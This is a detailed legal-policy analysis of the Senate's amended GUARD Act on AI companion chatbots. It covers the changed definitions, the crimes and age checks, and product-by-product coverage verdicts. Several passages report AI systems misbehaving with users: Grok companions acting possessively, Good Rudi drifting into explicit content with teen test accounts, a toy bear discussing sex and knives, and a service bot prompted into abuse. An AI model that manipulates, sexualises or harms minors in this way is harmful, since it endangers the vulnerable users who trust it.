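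The introduced text required companies to collect "age data" and verify each user's age, while the reported text requires them to establish only whether the user is an adult. The introduced text also required every user to go through every verification measure a company used, so a company that offered both a face scan and an identity-card check would have had to put everyone through both. The reported text drops that rule and lets companies rely on age information that a bank, app store or device account already holds.

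One stricter new rule on age checks would bar companies from hiring a verification firm that is based in, or closely affiliated with, a "covered nation", a term in defense law for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The amendment also extends the bill's data-security duties to outside verification firms. The introduced text had placed those duties only on the company that hired the firm.

### Fewer companies covered

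The introduced text placed duties on anyone who "owns, operates, or otherwise makes available" an AI chatbot. That wording would have covered an employer that ran a chatbot for its own staff, and could have covered a developer that owned a chatbot another company offered to the public. The reported text covers only those who make a chatbot publicly available to end consumers.

This change gives some support to Hawley's statement at the markup, according to K-12 Dive's account, that the bill would not affect schools that use chatbots for education. Neither text exempts schools, but a company that supplies a tutor only to school districts may have no duties under the reported text. Under the introduced text, it would have had to verify every pupil's age unless the tutor qualified as a narrow product.

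Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, told K-12 Dive that classroom tutors that take on a persona can fall into a "gray area." The amendment makes the persona more important because a persistent character is now part of limb (B). If pupils download such a tutor from a public app store, its provider could not rely on the new definition of covered entity.

The new definition also drops the reference to individuals in the United States. Courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the country, so this omission probably changes little.

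### Narrower crimes and a weaker enforcer

The introduced text made it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "poses a risk" of soliciting, encouraging or inducing minors to engage in sexual conduct. Prosecutors would not have needed to show that the chatbot had done any of this. Determined users can get many language models to produce sexual text, so a developer would have struggled to deny knowing about some risk. Under the reported text, the crime applies only if the chatbot engages minors in such conduct, or describes or shows it to them.

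That change also extends the crime beyond what a chatbot might lead a minor to do, to also cover what the chatbot itself produces for a minor. An erotic story written at a teenager's request now falls within it more clearly.

The violence offense never contained the "poses a risk" wording, but the introduced version was broad because it did not mention the user's age. If a chatbot had urged a 30-year-old to kill himself, its provider could have faced prosecution. The reported text covers only what a chatbot does to minors and drops the verbs "encourages" and "promotes". Dropping them makes it harder to prosecute a provider whose chatbot speaks approvingly of self-harm without urging anyone to do it.

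Both crimes originally applied to people who "design, develop, or make available" a chatbot. The amendment removed "design" and "develop", so a laboratory that builds a model but leaves the public product to another company would be much less exposed to prosecution.

The amendment also removed the Attorney General's power to issue subpoenas and compel testimony in civil investigations. Investigators would have to rely on cooperation or other laws until they filed a suit and could demand evidence from the company. The introduced text also let the Attorney General issue "any regulations necessary to carry out this Act". The reported text bars rules that add new requirements or that cover the development, deployment or general operation of AI systems outside the Act's scope.

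### Higher penalties and unchanged duties

The amendment raised the maximum penalty for both the crimes and the civil violations from $100,000 to $250,000. Each civil violation counts separately, so if a court treated each of 1,000 wrongly admitted minors as one violation, the most a company could owe would rise from $100 million to $250 million.

The disclosure duties still apply to every AI chatbot that the public can use. The amendment removed the requirement that a chatbot repeat every 30 minutes that it is an AI, but kept the requirement to repeat the notice about professional services. In a three-hour conversation, a chatbot might tell the user once that it is not human and several times that it does not provide psychological services.

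The amendment also left the ban on minors absolute. It added no way for parents to consent and no appeal for users whose age a check gets wrong, two omissions EFF had criticized in its first response to the bill.

### The end of the design test

Because the reported definition has no design test, it could cover products that the introduced definition missed.

Suppose a company sells hobbyists a coding assistant that has no name or personality. The company built and advertises it only for writing and fixing code, but it runs on a general language model and can discuss other subjects. A 16-year-old who is using it to build a game mentions that his best friend has stopped speaking to him. The assistant expresses sympathy and asks what happened. He returns to the subject most evenings for a month, and the assistant, which remembers earlier sessions, keeps asking how things are with his friend.

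Under the introduced text, the company would have had a good defense, because it could have used its plans, instructions to the model and advertising to show that it had designed a programming tool and that the boy's confidences were a side effect. That evidence would not help under the reported text. The month of conversations about the boy's friend would satisfy the lead-in and limb (A), as the homework tutor's conversations about the divorce would, so the company would be offering an AI companion without age checks.

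The old defense was not certain to succeed. On EFF's broad reading of "facilitate", a company that gives its assistant a warm manner and a long memory has designed something that facilitates emotional interaction, however it advertises the product, so the introduced text would have covered the coding assistant too. The Attorney General could also have argued that a company that knew about these conversations and left the product alone had accepted them as part of the design. The new definition is therefore broader for this product only if a court would have read "designed" narrowly enough to exclude it under the old one, which seems likely but is hard to prove.

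The amendment could take other products outside the ban, such as a language-learning app in which a pupil orders coffee from a simulated waiter in one session and buys a train ticket from a simulated clerk in the next. The introduced text would probably have made the app a companion because it is designed to simulate interpersonal interaction. Under the reported text, it probably is not one, because its characters do not persist between sessions, show attachment to the pupil or encourage the pupil to confide in them.

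The change also affects how a company would prepare for the law. A company would have needed a record of what it meant to build under the introduced text, but under the reported text it would need to know what its chatbot says in long conversations. That means testing the product and probably reviewing some users' chats, which could be the harder task for a company that wants to keep those chats private.

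### EFF's view of the amended bill

After the amendment, EFF still opposed the bill but conceded that "Congress did improve this bill". In its new assessment, which Techdirt republished on 14 May as *Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain* (2026), EFF accepted that the changes addressed some of the broadest concerns. It welcomed the sponsors' recognition that the old definition could have covered AI systems that are not chatbots, including search engines. It also noted that the new text allows more ways to verify age, but objected that they still depend on a user's real-world identity.

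EFF's remaining complaint about breadth was that the companion definition is "unclear at the margins". The unsettled meaning of "emotional interaction" supports that complaint. But EFF made the definition look broader than it is by quoting the phrases about emotional disclosures and a persistent persona while leaving out the lead-in and the second half of limb (B), on how the chatbot presents itself.

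EFF also did not mention that the amendment removed the design test, and it still described the amended bill as focusing on systems "designed to simulate" emotional or interpersonal interactions. Of the amendment's changes, this removal would best support EFF's concern about products never meant as companions.

The higher penalties made EFF more worried than before. It argued that small developers might block younger users, disable conversational features or avoid building some tools. The amendment changes how companies would weigh these options. Under the introduced text, every chatbot company would have had to find out which users were minors, so a company worried about penalties could have turned them away at little extra cost. Under the reported text, a company unsure whether its chatbot is a companion would not know its users' ages unless it began checking them. Removing the features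 that make the chatbot resemble a companion may often be cheaper than checking ages, so adults could lose those features too.

Under either text, a state attorney general who sued under the Act could obtain only an injunction, a court order to stop or correct the violation. EFF, however, wrote that federal and state officials would both enforce the fines.

### Why many news accounts describe the old text

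Reporters who covered the markup did not have the new text in time for their first stories. Mollenkamp's *Ban on kids' companion chatbots advanced by Senate committee*, published on the day of the vote, described age checks for chatbot users generally, a $100,000 penalty and a reminder every 30 minutes. The syndication site ArcaMax carried the story with those details.

Roll Call, a congressional news outlet, later revised its story to say that the committee adopted the amendment during the markup and released it afterwards. It also corrected its descriptions of the penalty, the reminder and the scope of the age checks, but left in one sentence saying that chatbot providers in general must verify ages.

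The Senate Judiciary Committee's meeting opened at 10:15 a.m., and the committee sent out its notice of the results at 6:11 p.m., too late for reporters on early deadlines. The notice identifies the amendment by its number, OLL26484, but does not summarize its changes.

Some quoted criticism also predates the amendment. Before the markup, Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology industry group, called the bill an "overinclusive, blunt mechanism" and warned that it would create stores of identity documents for criminals to steal. Roll Call kept her statement in its revised story, where readers could take it as criticism of the new text. Her warning about data still applies to companion providers, but her complaint about breadth concerned the version the committee replaced.

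Grassley reported the bill without a written report, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket's *A bill to require artificial intelligence chatbots to implement age verification measures* (2025), so no committee report explains why the design test disappeared or what "social entity" means. Committees often use such reports to explain each section, and some judges consult them when a law is unclear. The bill's official title, which describes a measure "to require artificial intelligence chatbots to implement age verification measures", has not changed.

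The penalty is the quickest way to tell which version an article describes. An article that gives a maximum of $100,000 is describing the introduced text or the House bill.

### The House bill still uses the old text

Representatives Blake Moore and Valerie Foushee introduced H.R. 8623 on the day of the Senate markup. *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (Office of Congressman Blake Moore, 2026) presents it as the House companion to Hawley's bill. But the text of H.R. 8623, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), matches the version Hawley introduced in October, apart from the year in its title. The sponsors may have prepared it before the Senate amendment was available.

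H.R. 8623, the House bill, has the text from before the amendment, including the old companion definition, age checks for all AI chatbots, the "poses a risk" crime, the 30-minute reminder, the subpoena power and the $100,000 maximum. Its short title is misleading because it includes "of 2026", which marks the amended text in the Senate print.

Moore's summary of the bill lists the ban on companions for minors but does not mention that every chatbot user would have to verify their age. Foushee's statement that people under 18 "should not be able to interact with AI chatbots" goes further than H.R. 8623, which would still let a verified minor use a chatbot that is not a companion.

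The House does not appear to have amended the bill. In June 2026, Congress Docket's *H.R. 8623 GUARD Act* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to the Judiciary Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee. Congress.gov lists any later action.

The House has since passed a different bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, which would require parental controls for AI chatbots. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the vote on 29 June was 267 to 117. The Energy and Commerce Committee had assembled that package from 12 bills in March, before H.R. 8623 existed.

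If the House passed H.R. 8623 unchanged and the Senate passed the reported text, the two chambers would have to agree on one version before the bill could go to the President. Age checks for every chatbot user could return in that negotiation.

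## Which products the ban would cover

A product is clearly covered if it meets the reported definition of an AI companion on every plausible reading, and clearly outside the ban if it meets it on none. The status of many products is arguable because it depends on one of the bill's unclear terms. Companies also change their chatbots' features and age rules often, so a judgment about a product in 2026 may be out of date when the law takes effect.

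### Character.AI

Character.AI is the clearest case. Its users create characters with distinct personalities and publish them for others to talk to, as Giella explains in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. A character that keeps its name and personality from day to day meets limb (B) because it is a persistent persona that presents itself as a fictional character. The service often meets limb (A) as well. Common Sense Media describes it as readily offering "what feels like empathy and non-judgmental support" and quickly adapting to each user's preferences.

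The service should also meet the lead-in, since users return to the same character for an ongoing relationship. According to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, the company markets the service as "AI that feels alive". A character that only quizzes people on French verbs may not simulate a relationship, but that would help the company only if the bill's test applies to each character separately.

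A court would have a good reason to treat a whole service as one chatbot rather than test each character separately. The bill's duties apply to "any person" who makes an AI chatbot publicly available to end consumers. If each character were a separate chatbot, a 16-year-old who published one might be a covered entity and have to verify the age of everyone who talked to it. If the whole service is the chatbot, the duties apply to the company that runs it.

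In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 and limit it to two hours a day until then (Fortune, 2025). eSafety dates the change to 25 November. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the platform's characters. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes one of these formats, Stories, as a visual experience in which the user chooses how the characters and plot develop.

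Stories might fall outside the bill even though they use the same characters. Under the bill, an AI chatbot must accept open-ended input, and teenagers who only pick from a menu of plot choices don't provide any. A story about two characters also doesn't simulate a relationship "with the user". Both arguments would be weaker if teenagers could type their own premises or write themselves into the plot.

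The Kentucky Attorney General's January 2026 complaint against the company alleged that Stories lets minors set up explicit and romantic scenarios between bots. Even if that is true, romance between two bots would not meet limb (A), which concerns affection toward the user. The bill's separate crime of showing sexual material to minors would be more relevant, but it also applies only to AI chatbots.

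A bigger problem for Stories is that it shares an app with the chat feature. If a court treated the whole Character.AI service as one AI companion, the ban would keep minors out of all of it. The company would then have to move Stories to a separate app to keep it open to minors.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

Another company will probably own Character.AI by the time any ban takes effect. Its operator, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it restructures or sells its assets. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company described a year of "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would wind down the platform if it received no suitable bid.

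*Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that 42 attorneys general were trying to stop the auction. Giella quotes one of them, Anthony Brown of Maryland, who said that children had trusted the chatbots "with their innermost thoughts and deepest fears". Brown was arguing about privacy, but what he described is very close to the "emotional disclosures from the user" in limb (A).

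The company announced the result on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform, including its brand, apps and AI models, with a bid of more than $32 million. A Disney affiliate won a license to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Adult users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but no under-18 accounts or data would transfer to the new owner. The court still had to approve both deals. A hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to close the deals around the end of the month.

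If the sale goes through, Smirks and Pangs would be the covered entity. It would still have the bill's duties if the sale left out minors' accounts, because the seller can exclude only the accounts it has identified as belonging to minors. The account of a 15-year-old who gave an adult's birth date could still end up in the sale, so Smirks and Pangs would have to check every account holder. The announcement does not address whether minors could open new accounts.

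### Replika

Replika describes itself as "the AI friend to do life with". By mid-2026 the company was advertising a companion that remembers what matters to the user and reaches out over time, with lifelike avatars and video calls. The regulator eSafety explains in *Replika* that the chatbot can play a friend, sibling, mentor or romantic partner, and that its mood depends on what users say, how often they talk to it and how many gifts they buy it. Such a product simulates a lasting relationship and meets both parts of the definition.

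Replika also invites users to confide. According to its *Privacy Policy*, in force in November 2026, the website may ask new users about their relationships and "what is on your mind lately" before they have created an account. In the same policy, Replika tells users not to share health information in their conversations, but that instruction would not take it outside limb (A), which depends on what happens in the conversations.

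Replika already limits its service to adults. It asks for a date of birth, refuses registrations from anyone under 18 and deletes any account it discovers belongs to a minor. But it may check a selfie or an identity document only where the law requires it or where it has reason to doubt the user's stated age. The GUARD Act would change little about Replika's formal age limit, but it would require every user, including adults, to pass such a check.

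### Grok's companions

Grok, a general-purpose assistant from Elon Musk's AI company xAI (which now calls itself SpaceXSI), also offers companions, which are animated characters with their own personalities. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* describes tests that ran into January 2026 with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. The most popular companion, Ani, is a flirtatious anime-style character meant for adults. Users raise their relationship level by spending time with a companion and doing things it likes, and unlock clothing for it by keeping a "streak" of regular use. The companions also send notifications inviting users back, and testers saw them act possessively and compare themselves with the user's real friends.

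These companions fit the definition very closely. Their relationships with users are sustained because they advance through levels, their possessiveness suggests attachment to the user, and each companion is a persistent fictional character.

SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* set the minimum age for Grok at 13, and eSafety's *Grok* adds that users aged 13 to 17 need a parent's or guardian's consent. In Common Sense Media's tests, the website did not ask for an age and the app accepted whatever age the user gave. Users who said they were under 18 could talk to only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi.

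The ban would also bar minors from using Good Rudi, because it is a persistent fictional character that the company offers as a companion. Common Sense Media found that in long conversations, Good Rudi began to reply in the voices of the adult companions and with sexually explicit content.

It is less clear whether the ban would cover the rest of Grok. If the app counts as one chatbot, Ani and Good Rudi make all of it an AI companion, and a 17-year-old could no longer use it to check a physics answer. There is a stronger argument that the ban would not cover the public @grok account on X, which answers people who tag it in a post. Common Sense Media's testers found that its replies were shorter than the app's and showed less empathy and relationship-building. A company that wanted to keep both products open to minors would be wise to separate them completely from the companions.

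### Meta's AI characters

Meta began letting Americans create AI characters in July 2024, and people can chat with them in Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. A character may be a cooking expert or a devoted boyfriend. The ban would cover Meta's characters because the boyfriend would meet both limbs of the definition. Limb (B) requires only "at least one" persistent persona, so Meta could not avoid the ban by pointing to its cooking experts.

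Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built a new version with parental controls. The GUARD Act has no exception for parental consent, so under the act Meta could offer teenagers the new version only if the characters no longer acted like companions.

Teenagers could still use Meta AI, the company's general-purpose assistant, during the suspension. It raises much the same questions as ChatGPT, with the added difficulty that it is in the same apps as the characters.

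### ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and My AI

The large assistants have a stronger defense. None plays a fictional character unless a user or developer sets one up, and none unlocks new outfits as a reward for daily visits. They are most exposed under the second route in limb (A), because people tell them about their troubles and usually get sympathetic replies. They are also too general to qualify for the exclusion for narrow products.

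ChatGPT is harder to classify because of its memory. Since April 2025, it has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations, so it can return to a breakup that a teenager described days before. OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13 with a parent's permission. In September 2025 it introduced controls that let parents turn off memory for a teenager's account, and in January 2026 it began estimating users' ages so that it could limit romantic and sexual role play, among other things, for users it believed were minors. These measures make ChatGPT less likely to show persistent affection toward a teenager, but teenagers can still confide in it and receive long replies.

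Some users grow attached to ChatGPT. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many people complained about losing a friend that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A user's attachment is not part of the Act's definition of an AI companion, so the complaints would be evidence of emotional conversations but would not be enough to show that the ban covers ChatGPT.

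The same question applies to Gemini, Google's assistant, which Google began opening to children under 13 in 2025 through parent-managed accounts. These children would lose access, even with their parents' approval, if Gemini counted as a companion under the Act.

Claude is the least affected in practice, because its maker, Anthropic, required users to be at least 18 under the terms in force in early 2026. Under limb (B), Claude arguably has a persistent identity, because Anthropic deliberately gives it a consistent character, which the company described in a long public document in January 2026. When people ask whether it is conscious, Claude tends to answer that the question is open. That is different from holding itself out as "a sentient being", so limb (B) probably doesn't apply unless any chatbot with a name and a personality counts as a "social entity". If a court found Claude to be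 a companion, Anthropic would have to replace its age rule with an age check for every user.

My AI comes closer to being covered than the other three. Snap released it to all Snapchat users in April 2023 and put it at the top of the chat list, above the user's friends. Users can rename it and dress its cartoon avatar. Snapchat accepts people from the age of 13, and since January 2024 parents have been able to switch My AI off. A chatbot with a face and a place among a teenager's friends looks much more like a "social entity" than an assistant with neither. Snap could argue that the bot mostly suggests gifts and answers trivia questions, and that a spot in a list doesn't simulate a relationship. It might well lose that argument if the judge had read a month of a lonely 14-year-old's messages to the bot.

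### Whether the bill would ban ordinary chatbots for children

At the markup, Hawley called the bill "a common sense, targeted, tailored effort" (quoted in Duball) and assured colleagues that it would not ban chatbots. That was literally true, since the ban applies only to AI companions.

His assurance is less reliable for the assistants that teenagers use most. It holds for a teenager who only asks ChatGPT about photosynthesis. But some teenagers also confide in it about their parents' fights, which could bring the assistant under limb (A). Adam Raine, whose case helped prompt the bill, first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, according to his parents' lawsuit. The Record reports that he died in April 2025, at 16, after interacting obsessively with it.

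*The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, disputes Hawley's description. Minors could still use other chatbots under the bill, so ITIF overstates its reach by calling it "a ban to keep them off chatbots entirely". ITIF also defines companions as chatbots designed to show empathy, ask personal questions and provide emotional support. The reported text applies regardless of what a chatbot was designed to do, and it can cover chatbots that don't ask personal questions.

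ITIF's claim that minors would lose companions such as tutors and coaches is better supported. The bill treats a friendly coach the same as a flirtatious one if both keep up a relationship with the user.

The accuracy of Hawley's statement therefore depends mostly on whether "sustained" applies to "emotional interaction". If it does, the ban wouldn't cover an ordinary assistant that handles a sad message kindly and returns to the task, and the statement is fair. If it doesn't, ChatGPT and Gemini probably already count as companions. Even on the narrower reading, the ban would probably cover an assistant that encourages a teenager to confide in it every evening, which may be what the sponsors want.

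### Whether a company could redesign its chatbot to avoid the ban

A provider could try to keep minors as users by removing the features that make its chatbot act like a companion. Some of these changes would give much more protection than others.

Removing a chatbot's personas would take it outside limb (B) but would not affect whether it falls under limb (A). A nameless assistant would still count as a companion under limb (A) if it told a boy every night how much it valued him.

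Turning off memory would help with the lead-in, because a chatbot that retains nothing between conversations can't easily sustain a relationship from one day to the next. But a single conversation about a girl's loneliness could still last five hours. Memory also has to be off everywhere. If the user can scroll up and continue last week's conversation, the model will still receive the earlier text, even with the memory setting off.

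Restricting emotional replies would give the most protection, since it deals with the lead-in and with both routes through limb (A). The chatbot could answer a painful disclosure with a kind sentence, give the number of a crisis line and suggest an adult to talk to. But this change would also have the most serious drawback, because a teenager who cannot bring herself to talk to an adult may stop talking altogether when the chatbot turns her away. A company might reasonably worry more about that risk than about the GUARD Act.

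Each of these restrictions would also have to work reliably. The definition depends on what the chatbot does, so a rule in its instructions wouldn't keep it outside the definition if the model doesn't follow it. The companion Good Rudi already had restrictions for teenagers, but they weakened as the conversation grew longer, and it drifted into explicit content. A short test before launch would probably have missed the problem.

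A company that wanted to keep a companion for adults would also have to decide who gets the restricted version. If it gave that version only to users it believed to be minors, some minors would reach the companion without a proper age check. It would be safer to start everyone with the restricted chatbot and have adults pass an age check to unlock memory and affection.

This arrangement complies with the bill only if the restricted chatbot and the companion count as separate products. Otherwise, the Attorney General could argue that minors were using an AI companion with some of its features turned off. The bill makes no allowance for good-faith safeguards and provides no way to get a design approved in advance.

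Character.AI took a more drastic approach with Stories, which offers minors a menu of choices instead of a chatbot. A menu is much easier to defend than a filter on free conversation, but a teenager who came to talk may not want it.

### Therapy apps, tutors and game characters

Whether a therapy app would count as an AI chatbot depends partly on whether it runs on a script. Woebot, which closed its app in June 2025, used dialogue written by its staff, so it would have had a good argument that it was not an AI chatbot. A therapy app that runs on a language model would almost always meet limb (A). A person's feelings can concern a job, a brother or a football team, so an app that discusses them all responds on a wide range of topics, even though its company could argue that therapy is a narrow purpose.

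An app that only teaches breathing exercises could qualify for the exclusion. A therapy chatbot that patients can get only through a hospital might also fall outside the ban, since its maker could argue that it isn't "publicly available". That argument would fail if the app were also in a public app store.

Tutors range from plain homework helpers, whose status depends on what pupils tell them, to characters that pupils get to know. In September 2024, the language-learning company Duolingo introduced video calls with Lily, a sardonic teenager from the app's cartoons. She talks with paying subscribers and brings up facts from earlier calls. She is persistent and openly fictional, so she meets limb (B). Whether she meets the lead-in is harder to decide, because remembering that a learner has a dog makes for better Spanish practice but also resembles what a friend would do. Duolingo could strengthen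 its case by having Lily forget everything except vocabulary and grammar mistakes.

Game characters also tend to meet limb (B), and any that fall outside the definition tend to do so because they don't meet the lead-in. In May 2025, Epic Games put an AI-voiced Darth Vader into *Fortnite*, where players could recruit him and talk to him during a match. He was a persistent fictional character who could respond on many subjects, but an ally who helps for one match and starts over in the next hardly simulates a sustained relationship. A character who travels with the same player for a hundred hours, remembers her choices and tells her that he loves her would be a companion. Games have offered romances like that for decades, and the bill doesn't cover them as long as writers script every line.

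### Toys and voice assistants

The ban conflicts most sharply with AI toys, because their market is children. A talking bear that runs on a language model has a name, a character and often a memory, and a small child is likely to treat it as a friend. One such bear, FoloToy's Kumma, became notorious in November 2025 after researchers at the consumer group PIRG got it to discuss sexual topics and where to find knives. FoloToy suspended sales and later resumed them.

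The maker of such a toy would have a weak defense if it argued that a stuffed bear isn't an "interactive computer service or software application". The bear's conversation comes from software, which usually runs on a server that the toy reaches over the internet.

If a toy counts as a companion, the company could not lawfully let a child play with it, even if a parent set it up and passed the age check. The bill requires an account from "each individual accessing" the companion, which includes the child who talks to the toy. The ban would not cover a teddy bear that only plays recorded phrases. Whether it would cover one that chats but remembers nothing is open to argument.

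Voice assistants have a similar problem with shared use. Older ones, which set timers and read out the weather, mostly give fixed or looked-up answers and don't resemble companions. In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of its assistant that runs on language models. It holds open-ended conversations and remembers what users tell it, so whether the ban would cover it is arguable for the same reasons as with ChatGPT. If it were covered, a shared speaker would need some way to tell a verified mother from her unverified son. The GUARD Act has no exemption like California's for certain stand-alone speakers.

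### Models on a user's own computer

Some developers publish the files needed to run their AI models, which are known as open-weight models. Anyone with a reasonably powerful computer can download one and talk to it without an account or an internet connection. The bill deals poorly with this case because it was written for chatbots that a company provides.

A file of model weights can't hold a conversation until other software runs it, so a developer that only publishes the file probably doesn't make an AI chatbot available. The program that runs the model is closer to being an AI chatbot, especially if it comes with a model and a chat window, but it would still be a general-purpose tool that doesn't act like a companion. If a 16-year-old types in a description of an imaginary girlfriend, he has made the companion himself and hasn't offered it to anyone.

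But someone who packages those pieces into a ready-made companion app and offers it to the public would be a covered entity. They would have to require accounts and verify ages, even if the app could otherwise work entirely offline. A volunteer who shares such an app for free would have the same duties as a large company, because the definition of covered entity does not mention payment. The bill could therefore stop minors from downloading a ready-made offline companion from a law-abiding provider, but it would not prevent a determined teenager from assembling one.

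### Service bots and workplace tools

A retailer's chatbot that can discuss only the shop's own products, orders and returns should fall outside the bill, under the exclusion for narrow products. But keeping a chatbot to its subject is difficult. In January 2024, a frustrated customer of the parcel company DPD got its service chatbot to swear and write a poem about how useless it was. A chatbot that any user can prompt to do this is hard to describe as "unable" to leave a narrow purpose.

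A customer service bot that empathizes with customers probably wouldn't count as a companion, though EFF worries about such bots. A message like "I'm so sorry your parcel is late" doesn't suggest affection for the customer or start a relationship.

EFF's concern is more realistic for businesses whose customers are often upset and keep coming back. A customer may tell a health insurer's assistant about a miscarriage in March and a failed treatment in June. If the assistant remembers both, responds warmly and will discuss any topic, it could meet limb (A). The insurer can easily avoid this by restricting the assistant to claims and appointments.

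Internal workplace tools fail the third step because an employer offers them only to its staff. A 17-year-old intern could use the office assistant even if it had a friendly manner. A consumer version of the same product would need a separate assessment. Microsoft, for example, sells one Copilot assistant to employers and offers another to the public. In October 2025 it added an optional animated character called Mico to the public version.

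### Verdicts by product

The dates show when each provider's rule took effect, was announced or was last confirmed.

| Product | Features that matter | Provider's rule for minors | Part of the definition in play | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI chat | Lasting fictional characters that adapt to the user | No open-ended chat for under-18s (November 2025) | Limbs (A) and (B) | Covered |
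| Character.AI Stories | Guided plots with the same characters | Open to teenagers (November 2025) | Open-ended input; whether the service is one unit | Arguable |
| Replika | Friend or partner with long-term memory | Adults only (November 2026) | Limbs (A) and (B) | Covered |
| Grok's companions | Relationship levels, streaks, notifications | Good Rudi only, for users who say they are under 18 (January 2026) | Limbs (A) and (B) | Covered |
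| Meta's AI characters | User-made personas in social apps | Suspension for teenagers (announced January 2026) | Limb (B), often limb (A) | Covered |
| My AI | Avatar and a place among the user's friends | From 13; parents can switch it off (January 2024) | Limb (A); "social entity" in limb (B) | Arguable, closest to covered |
| ChatGPT | Memory of past conversations, sympathetic replies | From 13, with parental controls (September 2025) | Limb (A); "sustained" | Arguable |
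| Gemini | Sympathetic replies on any subject | Under-13s through parents' accounts (2025) | Limb (A); "sustained" | Arguable |
| Claude | Consistent character, sympathetic replies | Adults only (early 2026) | Limb (A); "social entity" in limb (B) | Arguable |
| Therapy apps that run on language models | Regular emotional disclosures | Varies | Limb (A) | Covered in most cases |
| AI toys with a memory | A named character that a child befriends | Made for children | Limb (B), often limb (A) | Covered in most cases |
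| Tutors with a lasting character | Memory of the pupil's life | Varies | Limb (B); the lead-in | Arguable |
| Game characters that converse freely | Fictional persona, often without lasting memory | Varies | Limb (B); the lead-in | Arguable; outside if each match starts afresh |
| Alexa+ | Memory, shared household device | Varies | Limb (A); "sustained" | Arguable |
| Models on a user's own computer | The user supplies any persona | None | Whether anyone offers a chatbot to the public | Outside, unless someone distributes a ready-made companion |
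| Retailer's service bot | Discusses only its own products | Usually none | Exclusion for narrow products | Outside |
| Internal workplace tools | Available only to staff | Set by the employer | "Publicly available to end consumers" | Outside |

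## What a provider would have to do, and how the age checks would work

The reported text would require providers of all AI chatbots to make a few disclosures. Only providers of AI companions would also have much heavier duties, which concern accounts and age.

### Disclosures for every AI chatbot

At the start of each conversation, an AI chatbot would have to disclose "clearly and conspicuously" that it is an AI system and not a human being. Its provider would also have to program it not to claim to be human or answer deceptively when a user asks whether it is.

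The bill does not define "conversation". Opening a new chat window presumably starts one, but a user who returns to last week's chat might be starting a new conversation or continuing the old one. A cautious provider would show the notice again. A banner above the chat should be enough, and the notice would not have to come from the character, because the bill defines a chatbot as a service or application. A talking toy with no screen would have to say the notice aloud.

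The honesty requirement is harder to apply to role play. Suppose an adult asks a companion playing a sea captain, "Are you a real man?" An honest answer would spoil the scene, but the bill makes no exception for fiction, even when the user asked for it. The provider could argue that the user was asking the captain, not the chatbot, and that an answer in character deceives nobody. Having the chatbot break character for a sentence would be safer. Even that is difficult to guarantee, though the bill requires the chatbot to be "programmed to ensure" honesty.

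The chatbot also could not represent, "directly or indirectly", that it is a licensed professional such as a therapist, physician or lawyer. A character named "Dr. Ellis, your therapist" would probably break this rule even with the banner above the chat. Every chatbot would also have to tell users that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services and that they should consult a licensed professional. This notice would have to appear at the start of each conversation and at "reasonably regular intervals", which the bill does not define.

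These notices would apply even to a songwriting chatbot that nobody asks for legal advice. An app that clinicians built to treat anxiety would also have to tell patients that it provides no psychological services, which might be false.

### Accounts, the freeze and repeat checks

The provider of an AI companion would have six further duties:

1. Require an account from each person who uses the companion.
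2. Freeze every existing companion account on the day the law takes effect, 180 days after enactment.
3. Verify that the user is an adult before unfreezing an old account, and whenever someone creates a new one.
4. Classify the user as a minor or an adult.
5. Refuse access to anyone whom the process determines to be a minor.
6. Re-verify accounts "periodically".

The freeze covers every existing account, even if the owner has already proved her age. If Replika checked its users' ages in the months before the effective date, the text would still require it to freeze their accounts on that date. The sensible reading is that a company could then rely on the earlier check and restore those accounts at once. A company that waited until the effective date to check ages would lock out all its users that day, including adults.

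The bill does not say what happens to an account that stays frozen. It does not require the company to let the owner download old conversations or, if the owner is a child, to delete them at her parents' request.

Re-verification can catch accounts that have changed hands and correct earlier mistakes. The bill's term "periodically" could mean every month or every five years. The Attorney General could try to set an interval by regulation, but the bill would not let the Attorney General impose new requirements, and a company might argue that a fixed interval is one.

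### Which checks the bill accepts

A check qualifies if, alone or combined with other checks, it can determine "with reasonable certainty" whether the user is an adult. The U.S. Senate text gives four examples and a catch-all, and a provider would need only one of them.

| Method | The bill's condition | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A government ID, or another form of ID that authentic documents corroborate | A teenager can borrow a parent's license unless the check matches it to the user |
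| Bank or credit card account | The age information comes from ID that the customer gave the bank | Some minors carry cards on a parent's account, so a card number proves little |
| Operating-system account | The age information comes from ID that the user gave the system's provider | Many people set up their devices by typing in a birth date |
| App-store account | The age information comes from ID that the user gave the store or the system's provider | Same, and people who use a companion on the web may not go through an app store |
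| Any other "commercially reasonable method" | It can determine whether a user is an adult | The bill sets no standard of accuracy |

The conditions on device and app-store accounts matter because much of the age information on phones is only what someone typed in. A California law enacted in October 2025, for example, requires operating systems to ask for a user's age at setup and send apps an age bracket. As signed, the law does not require ID, so the age bracket would not meet the GUARD Act's condition for operating-system accounts.

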